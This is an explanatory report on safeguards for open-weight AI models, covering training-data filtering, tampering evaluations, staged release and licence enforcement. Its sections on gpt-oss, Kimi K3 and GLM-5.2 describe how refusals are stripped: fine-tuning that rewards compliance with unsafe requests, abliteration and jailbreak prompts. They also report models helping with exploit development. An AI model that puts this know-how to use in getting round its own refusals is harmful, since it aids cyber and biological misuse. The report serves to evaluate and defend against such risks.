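Developers commonly filter some material from the training data of models they release, as Meta did for Llama 3 and Google did for Gemma 3, but what they remove varies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a language model's pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future versions. Filtering went further for two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose training data excluded large groups of viruses.

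### Finer filters and larger models

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a paragraph is dangerous, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in a document that looks harmless. Models do learn from short fragments. For example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to learn much about weapons.

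In the most effective version, the software replaces each medical token with a blank marker, never trains the model to predict it, and keeps the rest of the document. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, this one reduced the model's biology ability less than removing whole documents did.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. At the largest size, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used by the token-filtered model and about 1/30 of that used by the document-filtered model. The gap grew with model size, because the unfiltered models learned medicine faster as they got bigger. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in proteins.

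Resistance to fine-tuning is less certain to improve with model size. Rathi and Radford's larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones. The larger protein models needed relatively more on one of the tests. No language model in these 2026 studies had more than two billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has over a thousand times as many, so both trends could change in models that large.

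Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model against the filtered subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to be trained on to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

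| Safeguard, model with about one billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 and barely affected general text prediction, but the model lost more of its biology knowledge than with document filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar idea, adding false documents about biological threats to the final phase of training, but this often increased the model's score on the threat questions.

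The figure for document filtering is 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure used. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning how they are written, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. The models were also smaller and the subjects were different. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that filtering will always hold up for 10,000 steps.

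### Teaching a disposition during pretraining

Filtering training data limits what a model knows better than it changes how the model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge, such as how to modify a particular virus, comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no special facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any text about people. A model may also need to see toxic text in training to recognize it. In two studies O'Brien and colleagues cite, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data.

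Safety pretraining keeps dangerous subject matter in the training data but changes how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) had a small AI model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the risks, producing over 100 billion tokens of new text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes two further steps. The developer turns the most harmful pages into example conversations in which an assistant declines a request and offers a safer alternative, and inserts a warning marker in other harmful text. The model learns to refuse throughout pretraining instead of only at the end.

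This should make refusals harder to remove, but the evidence so far is poor. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a series of harmful examples also worked against them. Chen and colleagues point out that warning markers have a more basic weakness, because the model still learns the harmful material and a jailbreak may bring it out.

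Filtering knowledge out of training data can improve refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a model can easily learn to refuse when a subject is unfamiliar. But it would struggle to tell two unfamiliar subjects apart, so it would be hard to make it refuse questions about only one of them.

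### The problem of cyber skill

A filter needs a boundary between dangerous text and useful text. Biology has a rough one, because work on enhancing viruses has its own vocabulary and most people never need it. Even so, when Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in the neighboring subjects of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Offensive hacking has no comparable boundary. A programmer fixing a memory error needs to understand how an attacker could use it, and both can learn from a published security fix where the error was. Much of the remaining skill is general programming, which AI developers work hard to improve in their models. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

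Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but this lowered the model's score on the company's own security test only modestly, which suggests how difficult it is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A stricter filter might have lowered the score further, but it would probably also have removed a good deal of ordinary technical writing.

### Why the choice comes before training

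A developer has to decide what to filter before training the model, because deleting a document afterwards does not change the weights. Applying the filter later would require training again from scratch, which in *Deep Ignorance* would have taken about 120 times as much computation as the filtering itself. Unlearning takes less computation than retraining but, as the previous section described, is much easier to reverse.

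Filtering mistakes are expensive because a developer may learn that the filter missed something only at the end of a long training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names this slow feedback as one of the main obstacles to research on pretraining data. A pretraining filter also covers only the threats that the developer thought of before training began, whereas a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can retrain it when a new threat appears.

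The developer also decides for every later user what to leave out. A vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered model gets the same gaps as everyone else and has to fill them by training the model further or giving it documents. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects that the same methods could remove historical events or political views from a model. If someone filters a public dataset in this way, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

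Another technique avoids part of this problem by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can delete those weights before publishing the model and keep the complete version for vetted users. This technique also has to be set up before training starts.

Neither method can repair a model that is already public, and people who want knowledge that a newer model lacks can keep using the old weights. Filtering therefore protects most when a new model would otherwise be the first open model with a dangerous ability.

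## How can a developer test a model before publishing its weights?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a tampering evaluation, which involves removing the model's refusals, training it to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, and measuring what the altered model can do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, but few other developers have reported anything similar. Outsiders often test open-weight models only after release, when the results can no longer affect the decision to publish. A developer can also serve the model through an API for a trial period before deciding whether to publish the weights.

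### What a test of the served model misses

A company that serves a closed model can test it together with its filters and system prompt, because customers will use the same combination. An open-weight developer doesn't know what people will run. It needs to estimate how dangerous a version someone could make from the weights, which can be written as

$$\max_{a \in A(b)} C(a(\theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the published weights, $A(b)$ for all the alterations an attacker could make with a budget $b$, and $C$ for the model's ability to do a dangerous task. An ordinary test measures $C(\theta)$ while the model still refuses dangerous requests.

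A model's test scores before and after further training can differ greatly. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After training to remove the refusals and make it better at biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

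Refusals can make a test impossible to finish. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI could not complete a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Those refusals are part of what the public gets with a closed model, but in an open-weight model they would hide the ability the developer most needs to measure.

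A passing result also applies only to the version the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for testing modified copies before people use them, so the developer has to consider in advance how others could modify the model.

The budget $b$ that a developer should assume depends on who might attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety organization Concordia AI, distinguishes four groups. These are ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and organizations with resources like the developer's. The framework warns against considering these groups separately, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone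 else.

Even a thorough tampering evaluation gives only a lower limit on what attackers could get out of a model, since a cleverer attacker might get more. Casper and colleagues note that trying every combination of attack, settings and training data would take too much computation. Results are also hard to compare because evaluators measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as tokens, training steps or computing time. Tests that teach the model to be more dangerous cost much more than tests of its refusals. Any company that can train a large model can afford to try abliteration on it, and a series of fine-tuning runs like Hossain and colleagues' would show whether ordinary customers are likely to weaken its refusals by accident.

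### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

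Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and they report that this kind of training can leave scores on general tests intact.

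For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions and to find errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they gave it a browser and a command line and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

They compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a request.

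The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was much worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. An attacker could probably get much of that gain with far less than a million dollars.

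The training barely improved the model's cyber skills. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Training away refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and the browser was rarely useful. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and more practice at hacking puzzles did little to fix them.

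Repeated attempts would have helped the model more than training. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but an intruder in a live system would risk discovery.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and the company published the weights. The researchers admit they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Their training sets were small and their software tools were simple. They also didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, an obvious step for an attacker.

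The conclusion applies to gpt-oss, a model from August 2025. Open-weight models have since become much better at the long, multi-step tasks that gpt-oss failed, so other developers can use the same method but can't rely on the conclusion for their own models.

### The trouble with comparing models

OpenAI's second question was how much danger releasing gpt-oss would add beyond what people can already get, which is called marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Withholding one model protects very little if an attacker can download another that is equally helpful.

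The comparison was not quite fair, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open models, which would presumably have scored higher if they had been fine-tuned for the worst case too. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so it doesn't undermine the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues say that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarizes their conclusion as being that the release could add new biological risk.

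A more serious problem appears over a series of releases. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the best open model before it, a difference too small to worry about. After ten releases the best score has risen by 20 points, even though each developer can truthfully say that their own model added almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

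An absolute limit would prevent this drift, but someone has to decide how much help is too much. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because open-weight models lack server-side safeguards. They don't give a number, but they recommend weighing a model's abilities, its likely attackers and the places where people will use it against society's capacity to withstand the harm.

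Their framework also reintroduces the idea of marginal risk. Under it, an open model gets the most intensive testing when it surpasses the best closed models, and only light testing when it is well below them. Since the best closed models keep improving, a model that needed intensive testing one year could qualify for light testing the next, even if its abilities haven't changed.

### What developers report

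Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organization. The reports for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety. Those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had no more than three sentences about it, while the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a section. Some of the six reports were describing data used after pretraining, and choosing data at that stage probably does less to make a model resist tampering.

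Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The researchers caution that a developer may do work it doesn't report. They also recorded only whether a report covered a subject, not how good the work was. An unpublished test could still have influenced a developer's decision, but nobody else can check it or learn from it.

A wider review found much the same. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, a research institution, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests were mostly designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" practices. Of the 37 model families they examined, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one followed all four practices and most followed none. Casper worked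 on both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes tests with malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, and says it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst case rigorously. Developers have little reason to volunteer for tampering evaluations, because they cost money and a bad result either delays the release or gives critics a number to quote. Governments have not made up for the lack of testing either. In the United States, a voluntary review program for AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

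### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Outsiders may have little time to test a model before its weights are published, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot began serving the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on July 27, according to Forkast.

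The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test was AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network. The table combines the institutes' figures with more exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

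| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

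The simulated network has no defenders, and a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. In a real company, the first failure might raise an alarm. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during these tests. The tests used the served model, so any of Moonshot's customers could presumably have got similar help before the weights were published. For cyberattacks, publication mainly removed Moonshot's ability to notice an attacker and close the account, because there were few refusals to remove.

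The institutes switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3 rarely refused requests, so its results should also be close to its full ability as released. But the institutes do not report training Kimi K3 further, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and before July 27 they could not have altered it on their own machines without Moonshot's help. They also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

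Extra training might matter more for Kimi K3 than it did for gpt-oss. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why the model does well on general tests but poorly on exploits, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and the copied outputs would therefore lack answers to them. If this conjecture is right, Kimi K3's weakness at exploits comes more from a lack of specialized training than from a lack of general skill, and an attacker could provide that training.

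*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit done soon after release, tested the model on Moonshot's service with the provider's filter active, and tested the published weights at another host without it. This is a good way to measure what a filter contributes, but step-by-step reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so a difference in results could come from either the filter or the reasoning setting.

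### Tests that come after release

The main test results for GLM-5.2 came too late to affect publication, because Z.ai published the weights on June 16, 2026, and the American institute CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. CAISI (2026) rated the model's general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then about four months old. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow the model to help develop exploits.

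Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated the model higher, finding it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On ExploitBench, however, it scored less than a third as high as the leading models. Finding a flaw is a different task from building a working attack on it, and the leading models in the July comparison may also have been newer. If a developer ran only one of these tests, its conclusion about whether its model was safe to publish could depend on which one it chose.

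According to The Next Web, SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Removing refusals from such a model would change little on those tasks, and the main uncertainty is how much more capable further training could make it. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resists jailbreak prompts, but warned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards whatever the score.

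An earlier assessment of a Moonshot model tested for even fewer of the risks of an open release. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, after its release, on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and on how closely its answers followed Chinese government positions. It found a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. The published results don't show how often the model refuses harmful requests or how easily someone could remove those refusals. CAISI also found that a month after release, people had downloaded the model less than 5% as often as gpt-oss at the same age. Low uptake limits accidents but doesn't stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

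### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer opens access gradually so that it can still change its mind. It might start with a few trusted testers, then offer an API, and finally publish the weights, which is the only step it can't reverse.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and first gave it only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai then broadened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

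That account comes partly from Z.ai, and it leaves out what result would have stopped the release. Irregular found that the model would carry out offensive tasks, and Epoch AI found that it could build working attacks. The delay gave defenders time to use the model first and fix the flaws it found. There is no sign that the delay made the published weights less useful to attackers.

An API trial lets the developer see jailbreaks and uses it hadn't expected. The developer can then retrain the refusals, write better guidance for companies that will host the model, or decide not to publish. It can do much less about dangerous knowledge the model learned in pretraining. It also needs to test again after any change, and Tse and colleagues recommend doing so whenever the training data, the training method, the model's tools or the form of release changes.

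Ordinary API access doesn't show what people will do once they can alter the weights. A developer could learn more by offering fine-tuning during the trial. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving this service largely unrestricted, so that the developer sees realistic misuse. They expect attackers would then have little reason to disguise their training data.

This may be too optimistic, because an attacker who knows that the weights are coming in two weeks can wait for them and leave no record with the developer. Although serious misuse during a trial is a strong reason to stop the release, a trial without it is therefore only weak evidence that the release will be safe. A short trial, such as Kimi K3's 11-day one, is even weaker evidence.

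### Splitting a model between user and server

Split deployment stops short of handing over the whole model. The user's machine runs some of the layers, and the developer's server runs the rest:

$$y = f_{\text{server}}\bigl(f_{\text{user}}(x)\bigr).$$

The user runs the first half of the model, which turns the text into internal activations, and sends these to the developer's server, which runs the second half and returns the result. Because neither half works alone, the developer can still cut off a user or withdraw the model. Users can study and adapt the layers they hold, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

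The arrangement is slow, because each token needs a trip to the server and back. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers from the server's responses, or train replacements that behave the same way. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share of it that stays on the server.

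Two other techniques could let a developer keep some control during a trial. Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved, secure processors, which many researchers and small companies would not have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a developer could distribute an encrypted model and keep for itself the ability to prepare inputs. This is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

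## Can a license replace terms of service?

A license can influence identifiable companies that have a legal department and a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, but it does very little to restrain a person who runs a downloaded copy in private. Terms of service work because the provider holds the logs and can close the account. To enforce a license, the developer has to learn of the misuse, identify the person responsible and win a lawsuit, and the grounds for such a lawsuit are weak under American law.

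### A ban and a lawsuit

In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to build a "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips that talked to voters. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) uses the case to show how a provider enforces its rules. OpenAI did not have to go to court or prove any damage. If the developer had built the clone on downloaded weights under a license that forbids impersonation, the model's maker might have learned of it only from the newspapers, and its only recourse would have been to sue.

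One advantage of written rules over technical safeguards is that they can forbid a purpose. A phishing email can look identical to an honest one, so filters and trained refusals cannot reliably tell them apart. A license can still prohibit fraud, whatever the text looks like. Some rules also have no technical safeguard behind them. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice that their developers' terms restrict.

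California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, obliges developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to "require by contract" that licensees keep the labeling intact. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours. Revocation can end access for a customer who uses the model through an API, but it changes only the legal position of someone who has the weights, because the files still work.

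### From BLOOM to Llama and Gemma

Common open-source licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use software for any purpose. A researcher who worried about misuse therefore had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions on its use and not releasing it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed a license that allows use except for listed purposes, and presented it as a "legally enforceable" complement to legislation. Such licenses became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL.

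*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) gives two reasons for including behavioral use clauses in licenses. Legislation takes years, while new models appear every month. A developer may also know of a weakness that a general law could not anticipate. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes is fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents.

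The multilingual language model BLOOM was an early prominent case of a license that restricts how a model is used. People may build on BLOOM but may not use it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone will commit a crime. The license for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to provide "medical advice and medical results interpretation".

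Meta applied such rules to Llama, one of the most widely used model families. The acceptable use policy for Llama 2 forbade users to "violate the law or others' rights" or to practice medicine, law or other professions without a license. The Llama 2 license also protected Meta's business by prohibiting anyone from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", a restriction Meta lifted with Llama 3.1. In the April 2024 version of its terms for the Gemma models, Google claimed no rights in the models' output and made users "solely responsible" for it.

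A restriction that bound only the first person to download a model would achieve little. Henderson and Lemley write that open-weight licenses therefore generally require anyone who releases a product built on the model to use similar terms. Llama 3.1's license also requires a derivative model's name to start with "Llama", which makes its origin visible as long as people comply.

McDuff and colleagues collected 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 kinds. Nearly all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they otherwise differed, and the Falcon model's license had the fewest restrictions. The researchers worry that this variety confuses users, and propose standard clauses that developers could choose from. One of the four developers they interviewed said licensing was "not our expertise".

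### What the newest licenses restrict

Several leading Chinese developers have added conditions to their licenses in 2026, but the new conditions concern money. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares releases from five companies as of late August.

| Model | License | Condition for large hosting businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Custom | Separate agreement above $20 million in yearly revenue |
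| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Custom | Separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Revenue threshold of $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | MIT | None |

Moonshot based the Kimi K3 license largely on the MIT License, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The main added condition applies to "model as a service" businesses, which let outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. This condition doesn't apply to products that contain the model as a feature, or to services that pass requests to another host. Very large products must also display Kimi's name. Companies can use the model internally without meeting either condition, as TechInformed notes.

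The threshold applies to a company's total revenue, not to what it earns from Kimi. Huxiu gives the example of a startup that takes in $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, and owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement from the day it starts serving K3.

Developers are moving in different directions. MiniMax became more permissive after banning all commercial use of its earlier M2.7. Alibaba keeps a smaller model under Apache 2.0 to attract users but restricts its flagship. Among American developers, OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, while Amazon attached an acceptable use policy to Ergo. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses do not restrict what a model is used for, so a company can strip the refusals from an MIT-licensed model and sell access to the result without violating any use restriction.

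### How many models keep their restrictions

Behavioral-use licenses spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues examined 174,163 models on Hugging Face that had a license in January 2024. RAIL licenses covered 41,700 of them, or 24%, up from 1% in September 2022, and only Apache 2.0 was more common. Another 3,566 had the Llama 2 license. Text-to-image models made up the largest group under behavioral-use licenses, because Stable Diffusion had adopted one.

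RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons, so the most popular models were less likely to have them. The 24% figure also excludes models with no stated license. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face have no recognizable license label. If that was also true in early 2024, RAIL licenses covered roughly one in twelve models on the site.

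Jewitt and colleagues measured what happens to a license when other people build on the model. They traced 232,270 chains that run from a training dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. At the step from model to application, developers kept licenses written for machine learning, such as RAIL and Llama's, in 4.2% of cases and used a permissive license instead in 77.9%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a license with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known license did not carry that license over.

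These figures probably exaggerate how often the restrictions lose their legal force, because the researchers compared license labels, not the full texts. If a programmer publishes their own code under MIT and the program downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face, the MIT label doesn't change the model's terms. But the next developer often looks only at the label, and has no reason to suspect a restriction if it says "MIT". The sample also covers only popular models whose makers declare their training data, which few do.

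*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit covering 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects, used a narrower measure and found a lower figure. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, restrictive clauses were removed by switching to a permissive license. Carelessness may explain much of this. Software companies have tools that warn them when a component's license conflicts with their own, but these tools can't track a model from one site to another or handle a license that bans particular uses.

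None of these studies measures whether people obey the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for ways to find out, because researchers know little about how effective such licenses are.

### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

An open-source license gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, and the license grants permission on certain conditions. A user who breaks a condition loses permission, and the owner can sue for infringement even if the user never signed anything, because copyright applies to everyone.

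Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably can't be used to enforce a license on weights, because weights are probably not copyrightable. American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI model to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and does not treat that person as the author. Developers have a similarly indirect influence on weights, since they choose the data and the training method, and an automated process then sets billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes purely functional material, and a table of multipliers may well be purely functional.

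The best counterargument is that courts protect compiled software, which also consists of numbers that no person can read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights in any form. The small program that runs the model probably does qualify for copyright, but users can replace it with another. A developer could also argue that the weights contain copies of text it owns. That argument would be risky for an AI company, because authors and publishers who sue such companies claim that the weights contain copies of their text. Scholars have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and European Union law.

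Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must first click to accept the terms, and most American courts would treat that as a contract. But people often upload copies elsewhere with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those has not agreed to the terms. The developer might have a claim against the uploader, but the uploader may be an anonymous volunteer with no money.

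Even a valid contract may be unenforceable. State law governs contracts in the United States, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when that happens. In 1996 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, ruled that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, so claims based on one almost always survive. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite approach in 2022, when it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court ruled that its claim amounted to control over copying.

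Henderson and Lemley expect that narrow, specific bans on harmful uses could survive in some courts, while a ban on training rival models probably would not. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law isn't meant to protect. Courts also tend to uphold promises to pay, which would help Moonshot's agreements with hosting companies but not a ban on harassment.

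A developer that won its case would still have to show what it lost. If a fraudster uses a free model to write scam emails, the victims lose money, but the developer hasn't lost a sale. It could claim harm to its reputation, which is hard to put a figure on. By contrast, if a hosting company owed the developer 30% of $10 million in revenue and paid nothing, the loss would be $3 million.

Laws against hacking don't replace terms of service. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break the main federal hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who removes refusals from downloaded weights already has lawful access to the whole model. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not violate the federal ban on breaking digital locks.

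All of this concerns American courts. When a developer in Beijing publishes weights on an American site and someone in a third country misuses them, the developer also needs a court with authority over that person and a way to collect on the judgment. If the user is anonymous, the developer can't determine which court has authority or how to collect.

### A remedy nobody has tried

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce restrictions on harmful use. Many people have used Stable Diffusion and its descendants to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Nearly all of the models' licenses prohibit this, but no developer sued over it. When the San Francisco City Attorney took action in August 2024 against websites offering such images, he relied on California's law against unfair business practices rather than on any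 model's license.

The closest thing to enforcement came in March 2023, when Meta sent copyright notices asking sites to remove copies of its first Llama model that people were sharing without permission. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients started to contest the notices.

Cost does not explain this restraint well, since some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers may fear setting a precedent. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it, and a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could be used against them. Losing in court would be awkward too, because it would show every other user that the restrictions are unenforceable.

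### Steering companies

The better argument for licenses is that they can be useful even if individuals ignore them. A bank or a hospital will generally follow a license whether or not a court would enforce it, because its lawyers see no reason to take the risk. A cloud company will generally do the same if it wants early access to the developer's next model. Their compliance can matter because these organizations serve many people.

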